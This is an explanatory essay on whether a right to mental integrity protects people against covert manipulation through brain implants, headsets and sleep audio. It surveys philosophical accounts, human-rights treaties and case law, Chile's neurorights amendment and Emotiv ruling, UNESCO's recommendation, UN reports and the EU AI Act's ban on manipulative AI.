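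In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas argues that the right protects people against some actions that change their mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for and against the change. The publisher's summary in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) adds that the change must be significant. Secret brain stimulation is the clearest violation, but Douglas also includes subliminal images and loot boxes, the randomised rewards in computer games. *The Right to Mental Autonomy Its Nature and Scope* reaches a similar view by starting from a right to form attitudes in the light of reasons, which would protect against all nonrational interventions.

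This threshold clearly covers the jingle and the retuned implant. It partly covers the shopping street, where the user can still judge the jacket but not the warm light that the software puts around it. Most teaching falls outside it, because a good teacher gives pupils reasons, although praise and repetition also shape what they come to value. Music is harder to exclude, because a sad song does not give its listener a reason to be sad. Without some further limit, a café owner who plays one would violate the customers' rights.

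Requiring a significant change helps only if there is some way to measure significance. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a blog post about the book, Douglas suggests that significance may depend on how important the altered mental state is. A state can be important because many others depend on it, as with trust in the scientific method, or because the person identifies with it, as with attachment to a friend who died long ago. He is unsure whether later effects should count, such as when a drug slipped into your coffee makes you less gloomy and you then develop a passion for model trains. This matters for the implant, because the change in the man's pleasure is slight but leads him to reorganise his evenings around a paid service.

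The fourth candidate is loss of control, which can mean at least three things. It can't mean losing complete control over one's thoughts, because nobody has that. As Zohny and colleagues observe, most thoughts occur without our choosing them, and a hungry person can't decide to feel full.

Zohny and colleagues propose a second meaning, in which a technology threatens mental integrity if it bypasses reasoning in a way that reliably leaves people alienated from their own mental states, so that a mood or desire feels foreign to them. This keeps mental integrity distinct from autonomy in general, and it fits the patients who felt strange to themselves after deep brain stimulation. But it is a poor test for covert manipulation, because people feel less alienated the better the manipulation works. The man with the retuned implant thinks he enjoys the service because it is good, and the woman with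 the headband thinks she likes the drink. Zohny and colleagues could reply that such cases violate autonomy, and that mental integrity need not cover every wrong done to a mind. That reply is consistent, but it means the right would not protect the people this technology deceives most successfully.

In the third, more practical meaning, a person loses control of an influence if they cannot notice it, assess it or stop it. Café customers can hear the music and leave, and readers can recognise an advertisement, but the sleeper can do none of this. The headset's user can take the device off, but he has no reason to because he cannot tell that the street is adapting to him.

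| Influence | Any unconsented change | Harm | Bypasses reasoning | Causes alienation | Removes practical control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jingle during sleep | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retuned implant | Yes | Only if the service is bad for him | Yes | Unlikely | Yes |
| Adaptive shopping street | Yes | Only if he overspends | Partly | No | Largely |
| Ordinary advertisement | Often | Sometimes | Partly | No | Rarely |
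| School lesson | Often | Rarely | Mostly not | Rarely | Rarely |
| Café music | Often | Rarely | Yes | No | Rarely |

The most workable threshold combines several of these conditions by requiring a significant change, made without consent, that bypasses reasoning and that the person has no practical way to notice, assess or stop. It covers the implant and, if the jingle changed what the sleeper wanted, the headband. It excludes most music, teaching and advertising. The shopping street rightly remains a borderline case, because the answer depends on how much the software changes and how strongly those changes affect what he buys.

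Some definitions require a violation of mental integrity to be intentional, which would be a mistake for learning systems. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the literature, quotes several philosophers who describe the violation this way. As with manipulation, requiring intention would leave people unprotected against tactics that software found without anyone planning them. Intention seems more relevant to how severely to punish the maker than to whether the user has been wronged.

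### Can consent waive the right?

By Ienca and Andorno's definition, an intervention cannot violate mental integrity if the person has given informed consent. Zohny and colleagues disagree. They say a stimulator can increase a patient's autonomy while diminishing her mental integrity. For example, a patient with Parkinson's disease may accept that the device makes some of her feelings seem foreign, because being able to move matters more to her.

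Part of this dispute is about what "mental integrity" means. It can refer to a condition, having a coherent mental life, or to a right against interference. A person can agree to lose some of that coherence without anyone violating the right, much as a patient who agrees to an amputation loses a leg but is not assaulted. Both meanings are useful. Even when a patient has agreed to the loss, acknowledging it gives doctors a reason to look for a gentler device setting.

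To control their own minds, people must also be able to waive the right. On Bublitz's account, cognitive liberty includes the freedom to alter one's mental states with neurotechnology and the freedom to refuse. A right that nobody could waive would forbid treatment for depression. But consent means less when it is given under pressure. Tesink and colleagues discuss proposals to use neurotechnology on offenders, possibly in return for a shorter sentence, and a prisoner may accept such an offer mainly to get out of prison sooner.

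Consent is also limited in scope. The man had agreed to this kind of change, but the implant's vendor used it for a different purpose, so the vendor needed to ask him again. A clause in the original contract allowing "updates to improve the service" would not be enough, because he could not have understood from it that the company would make him enjoy its other product.

The hardest problem arises when the device alters the patient's wish to keep it. If the man learns what the vendor did and says, with the current on, that he is happy with the new settings, his answer may be a product of those settings. Asking him with the current off, as doctors did in the Dutch case of a patient who became manic, is not neutral either, because his depression may return and leave him feeling that nothing is worth having, including treatment. His consent before the operation has the same weakness, since he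 gave it while severely depressed.

A wish can still deserve weight even if a device helped to cause it. Someone who has recovered from depression has good reasons to want the treatment to continue, and can state them. A wish is suspect when the current produces it directly and no reason supports it. For the retuned implant, restoring the settings the patient's doctor chose before the update would give a fairer comparison than switching the device off. Those settings treat his depression without rewarding him for using the service. If he still wants the new settings after a few weeks on the old ones, knowing what they do and who profits, his consent deserves much more weight.

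This will not always be possible, because some treatments have no earlier setting that leaves judgment intact, and some changes may not reverse. In such cases, a patient could decide in advance what should happen if their wishes change, for instance by naming a relative who may ask for the stimulation to be reduced. But the patient may later sincerely object to that instruction, and following it would override them. The earlier wishes do not automatically take priority, for the same reason that the headset user's first answers were not a safe guide to what he should watch. If the patient agrees in advance to regular reviews by someone independent of the vendor, neither set of wishes has complete control, although this does not settle which is right when they conflict.

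### Is direct intervention worse than influence through the senses?

Many people feel that changing a mind with an electrode is worse than changing it with a picture. Bublitz and Merkel defend this view in a passage that Zohny and colleagues quote. They argue that people have most control over influences they can perceive, because they can reflect on sights and sounds and "modify and process" them. People usually cannot do this with current in the brain. The depression patient at UCSF, for example, could not feel the bursts that improved her mood.

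The best reply is that bypassing the senses is different from bypassing reason. Zohny and colleagues describe an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which three people played a game like Tetris together. Two of them could see where a falling block had to go and signaled to the third whether to rotate it. The signals were magnetic pulses over the third player's visual cortex, which that player saw as flashes of light. Sometimes the senders deliberately gave the wrong signal, so the receiver had to consider whether to believe it. The message bypassed the receiver's eyes, but the receiver could still judge it. The jingle enters through the ears in the normal way but reaches someone who can't think about it.

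The meaning of "direct" is also unclear. If it means touching the neurons, magnetic stimulation would not count, since it works through the skull. If it means affecting the nervous system without using perception, electrodes on a nerve in the neck that reduce pain would count too.

Bublitz and Merkel can answer that the senses usually give people some control, and that the law needs categories that work in most cases. The distinction also protects free speech, because a ban on changing minds through words and pictures would silence many people, while a ban on secretly stimulating people's brains would restrict others very little. Ienca and Andorno make a more modest claim. They accept that hypnosis and drugs threatened the mind long before neurotechnology, but argue that the new devices differ in degree because they allow more precise and reliable manipulation.

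The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the special status of the brain. His ethical parity principle, published in 2007, has a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that, because the mind extends into the environment, altering the external things people think with is ethically on a par with altering their brains, other things being equal. The weak version, which makes no claim about where the mind is, holds that the two are on a par to the extent that our reasons for objecting to brain alterations also apply to alterations of the environment. If we object to a stimulator because it secretly makes shoppers impulsive, we should object equally to shop lighting that secretly has the same effect.

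A critic can reply that other things are seldom equal. A shopper can leave the shop, but the man with the implant takes it everywhere and needs a surgeon to remove it. Stimulation may also be harder to detect or reverse. Levy can accept that these features often make brain interventions worse without accepting that their location in the brain does, since an external device could have the same features. The weak principle therefore still holds, but judging any case also requires comparing how secret, strong, lasting and escapable the two influences are.

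Tesink and colleagues explore what follows if the mind extends beyond the brain. They start from a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has dementia, looks it up in a notebook he always uses. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind.

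Suppose a mind can extend into objects outside the body, and a right to mental integrity forbids deliberately altering someone's mental states by altering their physical basis. Tearing the museum's address out of Otto's notebook could then violate his mental integrity just as erasing it from Inga's brain would violate hers. Tampering with a person's smartphone might too. Neurotechnology would no longer be a unique threat, and some devices would deserve protection as parts of a mind. Tesink and colleagues apply this to Patient R, whose implant warned her of epileptic seizures. She had come to feel that her new ability to act was inseparable from the implant, but after several years its manufacturer ran into financial trouble and made her have it removed. If the device had become part of her mind, removing it would violate the right even if it had caused her no distress.

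This would mean that the vendor altered part of the man's mind when it changed the software in his depression implant, even if no one could show an effect on his mood. A violation would then be much easier to prove.

Tesink and colleagues do not claim that the mind extends in this way, and the idea has well-known difficulties. If a notebook counts as part of the mind, it is hard to say what does not, a problem critics call cognitive bloat. One proposed solution is to count a device only if it and the person continuously influence each other. An implant with a feedback loop would count, but the adaptive shopping street might too, since the scene and the user's glances affect each other. It would be odd to call software designed to sell him a jacket part of his mind. Another difficulty is that taking away a prisoner's phone could infringe the right in the same way as a brain intervention. Tesink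 and colleagues accept this implication, but others may see it as a reason to reject the premise. Even someone who accepts the premise can hold that brain interventions are often worse, because Otto can copy a notebook and because opening the skull also violates the body.

A right to mental integrity can take account of the brain without being limited to it. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) suggests such a scheme for technologies that infer what people think or feel. The same basic rules would apply whether the evidence came from neurons or from someone's writing, but invasive sensors, close integration with the body or a closed loop could add stricter duties. The scheme would presumptively prohibit closed-loop intervention without consent if it materially affected a person's autonomy. All three invented cases use a closed loop, and none has consent for what the software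 is really doing, so whether the prohibition applied would depend on how much the software affected the user's autonomy. Horiuchi has not tested the scheme in practice or offered a measured threshold for that effect.

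## Do existing human rights already protect the mind?

Existing human rights law, as written, protects the mind. Three international instruments name mental integrity, and others protect privacy and freedom of thought in terms broad enough to cover a device that alters what someone feels or wants. But these rights chiefly bind governments, and the manipulator in each of the hypothetical cases is a company. Judges have also had almost no chance to apply them to neurotechnology. Advocates and critics of new rights agree on much of this, but disagree about whether to add rights or spell out what the existing ones require.

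### What the treaties guarantee

Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". The rest of the article concerns medicine and biology, including informed consent and bans on eugenics and reproductive cloning. Blasi Casagran's *Neurotechnology and Human Rights in Europe* notes that lawyers have mostly applied the article to medical and biological questions. Andorno's 2025 report for the Council of Europe, *Analysis of the existing European human rights framework*, found no definition of mental integrity in the drafting records or the explanatory reports. An EU network of legal experts said the right is fairly broad and covers, among other things, forced psychiatric treatment, loud noise and "brainwashing".

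Article 5 of the American Convention on Human Rights protects physical, mental and moral integrity. Chile has ratified the convention, but the United States has not. The committee of jurists that advises the Organization of American States considers the right to integrity clear in medicine, where it requires informed consent, but less clear for devices with no medical purpose.

The third instrument is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Its Article 17 protects the physical and mental integrity of disabled people on an equal basis with others. The article covers nearly everyone who has an implanted BCI today.

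| Provision | What it protects | May a state limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Charter, Article 3 | Physical and mental integrity | Yes, by law and in proportion to the aim |
| American Convention, Article 5 | Physical, mental and moral integrity | States may not suspend it, even in an emergency |
| European Convention, Article 8 | Private life, which includes psychological integrity | Yes, if lawful and necessary in a democratic society |
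| International Covenant, Article 17 | Privacy | Yes, unless the interference is arbitrary or unlawful |
| International Covenant, Article 18 | Freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Never the freedom of thought itself |

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in 1966, has the widest reach of the five. The European Convention on Human Rights has the most developed case law, although its text does not mention mental integrity.

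### Psychological integrity in the European Court

The European Court of Human Rights treats psychological integrity as part of the right to respect for private life, which is protected by Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Bensaid v. United Kingdom* (2001), a man with schizophrenia argued that deporting him to Algeria would damage his mental health. The judges accepted that mental health is a crucial part of private life, but ruled against him. In *Jalloh v. Germany* (2006), the police had forced a suspected drug dealer to take a medicine that made him vomit up a bag of drugs. The court held that this interfered gravely with his physical and mental integrity and amounted to inhuman and degrading treatment, which Article 3 forbids.

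Andorno concludes that cases like these are not entirely comparable to a hacked implant, because the mental harm in them followed indirectly from someone's abusive behaviour, whereas the implant would cause it by acting on the brain. That difference alone should not weaken a claim, since it would be odd to protect people from distress caused by the police but not by an electrode. A more serious difficulty is that the people in these cases suffered, while the man with the retuned implant feels slightly better than before and has noticed nothing.

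The court's decisions on personal autonomy, which it also places under Article 8, would help him more. In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), doctors gave blood transfusions to a Jehovah's Witness during emergency surgery, although she had refused them in writing. The court found a violation because the authorities had not properly respected her decision, even though the transfusions were meant to save her life. A lawyer for the man with the implant could argue that he too had a right to decide, whether or not the change was good for him.

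Such an argument would ask the judges to apply the Convention to something its drafters never imagined. They have been willing to do this since *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978), when they called the Convention a "living instrument" to be interpreted in the light of present-day conditions. The court set the limit in *Johnston v. Ireland* (1986), when it refused to derive a right to divorce from the Convention because no such right had been there at the outset. Protection against secret brain stimulation seems to fall within that limit, since the Convention has protected private life from the start and that protection already covers psychological integrity.

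Article 8 is a qualified right, however, so a government may interfere with private life if the law allows it and the interference is necessary for an aim such as public safety or the prevention of crime. A state that required violent prisoners to wear a stimulator could try to defend itself on those grounds.

### Why freedom of thought is absolute, and why its scope is uncertain

States cannot justify interfering with a person's inner thoughts, which lawyers call the *forum internum*, even in wartime. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights let states restrict only how people act on their beliefs, because actions affect others. An unexpressed thought affects nobody else, and people need to form opinions freely before they can vote, speak or worship freely.

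The right to freedom of thought is absolute, so courts may not weigh an interference with it against other interests. If every influence on a person's thoughts without their consent counted as an interference, states would have to abolish advertising. The right can therefore be absolute only if its scope is fairly narrow, and courts have done little to say how narrow. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, wrote in 2021 that its scope and content were still "largely underdeveloped and poorly understood".

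It is unclear what counts as a thought. A belief that one drink is healthier than another surely does. The faint pleasure that the retuned implant produces is a feeling, and some legal scholars would protect feelings only under the weaker right to mental integrity. It is also unsettled which influences are impermissible. Shaheed suggested considering whether the person consented, whether someone concealed the influence, how unequal the two sides' power was, and whether harm resulted. All three invented cases raise serious problems of consent and concealment.

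Article 18(2) of the Covenant forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief, but it may not cover manipulation through a brain-computer interface. In 1993 the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, explained coercion in terms of threats of physical force or penal sanctions. As Andorno points out, it is therefore unclear whether the clause covers someone who secretly alters thoughts without threatening anyone. The gap may be smaller than he suggests, because the general guarantee in Article 18(1) does not mention coercion, and Article 19 separately protects the right to hold opinions "without interference".

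### How far these rights bind companies

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints only against states, so a person cannot bring one against the maker of a brain-computer interface. But states have a duty to protect people from one another. The leading case is *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985). A man had sexually abused a 16-year-old girl with a mental disability, and a gap in Dutch criminal law meant that nobody could bring the complaint needed to prosecute him. The court held the Netherlands responsible for leaving her unprotected. In *Đorđević v. Croatia* (2012), it held Croatia responsible for failing to stop children from harassing a disabled man over a long period.

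By the same reasoning, a country with no effective law against secretly retuning an implant could breach the Convention. The patient would first have to exhaust the national courts. Years later he might win a judgment, but only against his government, because the vendor would not be a party to the case.

The EU Charter might provide a shorter route. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed workers to rely on the Charter's right to paid leave directly against a private employer. It is an open question whether anyone could use the Charter's right to mental integrity in the same way.

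Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should respect human rights and look for risks in advance, but the principles are not legally binding. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024) calls for binding standards, penalties, and independent assessments of the effects on human rights. Developers told the committee that they lack the expertise for such assessments, and start-ups complained that large companies can carry them out more easily.

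The committee also recognises that people may never learn that their rights have been violated, which matters especially for covert manipulation. Privacy law grew because people discovered that their telephones had been tapped or their letters opened, and sued. People who don't know they were manipulated won't sue, so the courts get no chance to clarify the law.

### The case against new rights

Bublitz, who co-proposed the right to mental self-determination, is also the best-known critic of neurorights. His 2022 article *Novel Neurorights* concludes that states should not adopt the neurorights proposed by Rafael Yuste's group and that lobbying for them should stop.

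Bublitz objects, in part, that the proposals are poorly founded because they make little use of human-rights scholarship and move too quickly from the novelty of a technology to the need for a new right. By analogy, the invention of a new poison does not create a need for a new right to life. He would rather give substance to mental integrity and freedom of thought, which are already in the treaties but have been neglected by lawyers.

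A second objection is rights inflation. Human rights have authority partly because there are few of them and they protect what matters most. Each addition makes it harder to insist that all of them are fundamental, and easier for governments to choose the ones they like. In 1986 the UN General Assembly asked that new human-rights instruments be consistent with existing law, of fundamental character and precise enough to create identifiable obligations. A new right against manipulation by neurotechnology could also imply that the older rights never covered such manipulation. A defendant could then use the new right to argue for a narrow reading of the old ones.

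Bublitz also finds the proposed rights too vague. A right to free will is the clearest example, because philosophers have not agreed on what free will is or whether anyone has it, and a judge would have to rule without an agreed definition. People sympathetic to neurorights have similar complaints about one another's proposals. Andorno considers Lavazza's definition of mental integrity too broad to be useful. He also rejects any positive right to brain enhancement because, he argues, public health services could not afford it and enhanced people would have an unfair advantage in getting jobs. He calls the proposed right to equal access to mental augmentation utopian.

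Finally, Bublitz objects that the proposals treat the brain as a special case without good reason. This objection is strong in the case of manipulation, because the best evidence that AI can change opinions comes from text-only chatbots, which a right limited to neurotechnology would not cover.

Joseph Fins, a physician and ethicist at Weill Cornell Medicine, raises a different concern in a 2022 article on Chile's constitutional reform. He considers the reform vague and premature, and fears that rules designed to keep technology out of people's brains will also keep it from patients who need it. In an experiment he helped run, published in 2007, deep brain stimulation enabled a man who had been minimally conscious for six years to speak and swallow food again. Such patients cannot ask for treatment or consent to it. Fins would judge a law by what it enables people to do, an approach he takes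 from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen.

In 2021 the psychiatrist Sergio Ruiz and colleagues argued that Chile's planned law on neurorights could damage brain research, as they said a 2012 patients' rights law had done. The 2012 law had barred research on people with mental or intellectual disabilities who could not express their wishes. A law can let a representative consent for a patient, so their argument supports careful drafting more than it counts against the right itself.

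### The advocates' replies

Members of Yuste's foundation reply that the existing treaties leave gaps. In *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology*, Genser, Herrmann and Yuste (2022) compared the main treaties with the rights they propose. According to Andorno, they found personal identity the least protected. The European Court of Human Rights has considered identity in cases about surnames, ethnicity on identity cards and access to information about one's origins. Those cases are very different from one in which an implant makes a shy man outgoing.

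Advocates can answer the charge of vagueness by pointing out that the old rights are vague too. Andorno quotes a standard textbook that calls privacy the "least defined and most unruly" right in the European Convention. Courts made it usable by deciding hundreds of cases. But this reply is weaker for covert manipulation, which will produce few cases, so a vague right might stay vague for a long time.

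The history of data protection is a better answer to the worry about rights inflation. Europeans first protected personal data as one aspect of privacy. The EU Charter then made data protection a separate right alongside private life, and few people would say this weakened privacy. Genetics is another precedent. Ienca and Andorno pointed out in 2017 that advances in genetics had led to new international declarations with new rights, such as the right not to know one's own genetic information.

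Advocates also argue that waiting for judges takes too long. Andorno argues that specific legislation has advantages over case law because it lets companies and users know the rules in advance, avoids different rulings from different courts, and does not depend on someone bringing a case. The objection about treating the brain as special is harder to answer for proposals that mention only neurotechnology. Farahany's cognitive liberty largely avoids this objection because it protects the mind against any technology.

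The dispute has narrowed since 2017. Andorno, who helped start it by proposing four new rights, now thinks whether a right is new or an extension of an old one is mainly a theoretical question. He wants the Council of Europe to begin with a non-binding recommendation and perhaps add a binding protocol later. He reports that hardly anyone still wants to rely on court decisions alone.

The critics are more persuasive about what existing rights mean. Each of the hypothetical cases fits under mental integrity, private life or freedom of thought without stretching those terms very far. The advocates are right that this is not enough, because a victim who suspects nothing cannot go to court. But a new right in equally general terms would have the same weakness. The headband's wearer needs a specific rule against advertising to people while they sleep, and an authority that checks whether companies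 obey it. A new constitutional right might push a legislature to write such a rule, but Chile's experience suggests that it may not.

### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv ruling

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that scientific and technological development serve people and respect life and physical and psychological integrity. The amendment also requires the legislature to regulate the use of technology on people and to protect, in particular, brain activity and the information that comes from it.

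Chile's constitution had guaranteed psychological integrity since 1980. This amendment added an explicit reference to the brain and an order to legislate, but it does not use the words "neurorights" or "mental privacy". The Advisory Committee therefore overstates the change when it credits the amendment with introducing a right to mental privacy and integrity. In December 2021 the Senate passed a bill to carry out the order to legislate, but the bill had not become law when the first case reached the Supreme Court.

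Guido Girardi, a former senator and the amendment's main political sponsor, brought that case. He had bought an Insight, an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv, and used it with a free account. The company stored his recordings in its cloud, and he could not export them without paying for a licence. He argued that this exposed him to hacking, re-identification and commercial use of his brain data. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it removed identifying details before using data for research.

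The court of appeal in Santiago dismissed the claim in May 2023. On 9 August the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision and found violations of Girardi's rights to psychological integrity and to privacy. The judges held that accepting general terms of use was not enough, because using someone's data for research requires specific consent for that purpose. They ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from his use of the headset. They also ordered the health and customs authorities to check whether the sale of the device and its handling of data complied with Chilean law.

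The case was not about manipulation, since the Insight records brain activity but cannot stimulate the brain, and Girardi did not say that anyone had used his data to influence him. The judges cited psychological integrity, but their reasoning was about storing and reusing data. A data-protection law that required specific consent for research could have led to the same deletion order. Blasi Casagran sees Chile as evidence that constitutional protection for neurorights is urgent and feasible. The ruling is better evidence that it is feasible than that it is urgent, because it is not clear that Girardi needed the constitutional amendment to win.

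The case does show how a constitutional right can be enforced against a company. Chile has a fast procedure, the *recurso de protección*, that anyone can use against the state or a private party. Girardi sued a foreign manufacturer and won without proving any loss. Someone whose headband had played an advertiser's jingle could use the same procedure and rely on the same right to psychological integrity. She could sue only if she found out about it, and she would have to file within 30 days of the act or of the day she learned of it. Girardi knew what to look for because he had spent years campaigning on the subject.

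### Changes in other countries

Few places have followed Chile in amending a constitution to protect the mind. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul added mental integrity to its constitution in December 2023, and senators proposed a similar amendment to Brazil's federal constitution that year.

Other countries have used weaker or narrower measures, which the Advisory Committee surveys. Spain has a charter of digital rights that mentions neurotechnology but is not binding. China has issued ethical guidelines for BCI research. France's bioethics law allows the authorities to prohibit techniques that alter brain activity if they pose, or may pose, a serious danger to health. Of these measures, only the French law directly addresses altering the brain, as opposed to collecting data from it, but a jingle or a slight change in mood would hardly meet its threshold of serious danger.

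### The UN Human Rights Council's position

In 2022 the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, asked its Advisory Committee to study neurotechnology. The committee's August 2024 report presents the arguments for and against new rights, and its conclusions are closer to the critics' position. It describes human rights as an "adequate and flexible" framework whose scope now needs clarifying. It also treats the four rights that Ienca and Andorno proposed as useful headings for adapting existing rights.

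In its report, the Advisory Committee treats attempts to manipulate someone through unauthorised access to their mental activity as a threat to mental integrity. It warns of immersive devices that adjust what users see according to their neural data, and of interference during sleep without the user's knowledge. It wants states to consider banning unsolicited exposure to neuromodulation.

Some of the report's factual claims go too far. It accepts that "mind-steering" is not yet possible, but also states that neuromarketing has already conditioned people's opinions and decisions, citing a magazine article from the *Harvard Business Review*. The brain-scan studies described earlier helped to predict sales, which is different from changing customers' minds.

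The committee asked for a further mandate to write guiding principles centred on freedom of thought. On 2 April 2025 the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution without a vote, according to the record of its *Neurotechnology and human rights* (2025). *Guiding principles for states on human rights* reports that the resolution asked the committee to draft recommended guidelines for applying the existing framework to the design, testing and use of neurotechnology. States therefore chose to interpret existing rights rather than ask for new ones. *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, describes the UN's early debates in the same way.

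The guidelines will not bind anyone directly, but they could influence courts, which often consult such documents when a treaty's wording is unclear. If the guidelines specified when a secret influence on mood or preference violates mental integrity, a judge could use that as a starting point for deciding the case of the retuned implant.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It is the first worldwide standard on the subject, and its provisions on manipulation are more specific than anything in the human-rights treaties. The Canadian, German and British commissions for UNESCO summarise the provisions paragraph by paragraph in a January 2026 brochure.

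Under paragraphs 132 and 138, states should ensure that consumer neurotechnology does not lead to misuse, abuse or manipulation, especially if a device exploits the brain's dopamine reward system. Under paragraph 139, people should have simple ways to opt out of neural sensing in products such as smart earbuds and extended-reality glasses. Paragraph 140 covers recommender systems, priming and nudging, marketing during sleep and dreams, neuromarketing, and closed-loop environments. Under paragraph 75, governments should not use neurotechnology for social control or to force people to conform.

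The brochure describes paragraph 140 loosely, as a call to address the ethical and human-rights questions these practices raise. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, by lawyers at Covington, describes the rules in more detail. States should prohibit the use of neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes and the use of neurotechnology for marketing during sleep. They should restrict, but not ban, the use of neural data for nudging, which means steering people's choices by the way options are presented, and neuromarketing should have its own rules.

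The ban on marketing during sleep applies directly to the hypothetical headband. It also avoids the hardest questions about mental integrity, because nobody has to prove that the jingle changed what the wearer wanted. The ban is precautionary, since the evidence that such advertising works is weak. It would do little economic harm, because hardly any business depends on advertising to sleepers. But it may not cover the smart speakers that worried sleep researchers in 2021. Those speakers neither measure brain activity nor time their sounds to it, so a company could argue that they are not neurotechnology.

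In the shopping street example, the Recommendation's broad definition of data matters more. UNESCO covers eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance as well as neural data whenever someone can use them to infer mental states. The headset's maker therefore could not avoid the Recommendation by removing the EEG sensor from the strap. But it could argue that a warmer light around a jacket is permissible nudging rather than manipulation, and the case would then depend on whether the practice is restricted or banned.

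None of this is binding. UNESCO's constitution obliges member states to put a recommendation before their national authorities within a year, but not to adopt it. Nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. The United States, where Neuralink is based, announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. Such recommendations can still influence law. Inside Privacy notes that UNESCO's earlier recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act, and that lawyers could cite the new one when enforcing existing privacy law.

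### The Secretary-General's report on justice systems

Secretary-General António Guterres's report to the General Assembly, *Human rights in the administration of justice* (A/81/351, 27 August 2026), deals with manipulation by the state in the justice system, where people have the least freedom to refuse. A suspect may agree to a brain scan to avoid looking guilty, and a prisoner may accept brain stimulation in the hope of release.

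Guterres asks states to prohibit the compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems. According to Inside BCI (2026), this includes brain-based lie detection, predictions about a person's behaviour, decoding that claims to read thoughts or memories, neuromodulation, and unlawful monitoring of mental states. Guterres also wants a ban on using neurotechnology for social control or to force people to conform, in language close to UNESCO's paragraph 75.

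Most of the report concerns reading the brain. Since the 2000s, police in India have given suspects an EEG test in which software looks for signs that they have experienced the events described in a series of statements about a crime. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the authorities may not force anyone to take a closely related test, but testing with consent remains lawful. Because the proposed ban includes neuromodulation, it also covers altering the brain, and would therefore apply to any scheme that required an offender to wear a stimulator.

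Voluntary use would remain possible, but under stricter conditions than the ordinary medical standard. People would have to give free, informed and explicit consent after access to an independent lawyer of their choosing, and they could withdraw it at any time. Because prisons and police stations are coercive places, Guterres wants courts to examine any claim of consent especially closely.

In two recommendations about private companies, Guterres asks states to limit the sale and reuse of neural data and to press manufacturers to examine how their products affect human rights. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) explains that without such limits, recordings from a gaming or wellness headset could end up in court. Claudia Fuentes Julio, a senior UN human-rights official, presented the report to a committee of the General Assembly on 15 October. Its recommendations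 do not bind governments, have no timetable, and do not cover companies that use a headband or an implant to influence their own customers.

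## Does European Union law prohibit manipulation through brain interfaces?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits some AI-driven manipulation, including through brain interfaces and virtual reality. But the prohibition applies only if the manipulation distorts a decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Of the three invented cases, only the retuned implant has a fair chance of meeting that standard. Consumer and data-protection law require less proof of harm and would probably help the people affected more.

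The prohibition is in Article 5(1)(a). The fullest guide to its meaning is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission says the article applies only if four conditions all hold: someone sells or uses an AI system, the system uses a forbidden technique, the technique distorts behaviour, and the distorted behaviour causes the harm. It also wants authorities to read the prohibition narrowly, because breaking it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

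### An AI system on the market or in use

"Use" covers a product's whole life, so it includes a software update to an implant that a patient has had for years. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission (2025) also confirms that the prohibitions apply regardless of when a system went on sale.

The software must count as an AI system, meaning it infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. Software that only follows rules written by people does not qualify, as the legal scholar Miguel Ángel Elizalde Carranza explains in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*. This could matter for implants like the one in the UCSF depression study, which followed a fixed rule once machine learning had found the right brain signal. A vendor that retuned such a device by hand could argue that no AI system was involved, but not if software had learned the new settings from patients' reactions.

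Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes are exempt, but those used by the police are not. Research is also exempt until a product goes on sale. The European Commission's example of exempt research is a study of how people respond to subliminal stimuli chosen by AI. The exemption for private, non-professional use would not cover someone who hijacked another person's device, because the Commission does not regard crime as a purely personal activity.

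### A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique

The Commission describes subliminal techniques as ones that influence people who are unaware of the influence, how it works or how it affects their decisions. Its examples include images flashed too briefly to notice, words masked by other sounds, and faint sensations on the skin, all of which reach the brain through the senses.

Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, says that machine-brain interfaces and virtual reality could make manipulation easier because they give more control over which stimuli people receive. This description fits a headset better than an implant, since nobody sees or hears a current in the brain. Elizalde Carranza notes that stimulation can alter brain activity without passing through perception, but would still class it as subliminal because it works below the level of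 awareness. This seems the better reading, since it would be odd to cover an image flashed too briefly to notice but not a pulse that nobody can feel. The recital also covers techniques that people know about but cannot control or resist, such as the craving at noon that a company announces in advance.

Paragraph 66 of the guidelines goes further than the recital by mentioning "dream-hacking" and "brain spyware". Its one worked example is a game controlled through headgear that detects brain activity. In the example, AI secretly trains the player's brain to reveal sensitive information, such as bank details, in a way that could cause significant harm.

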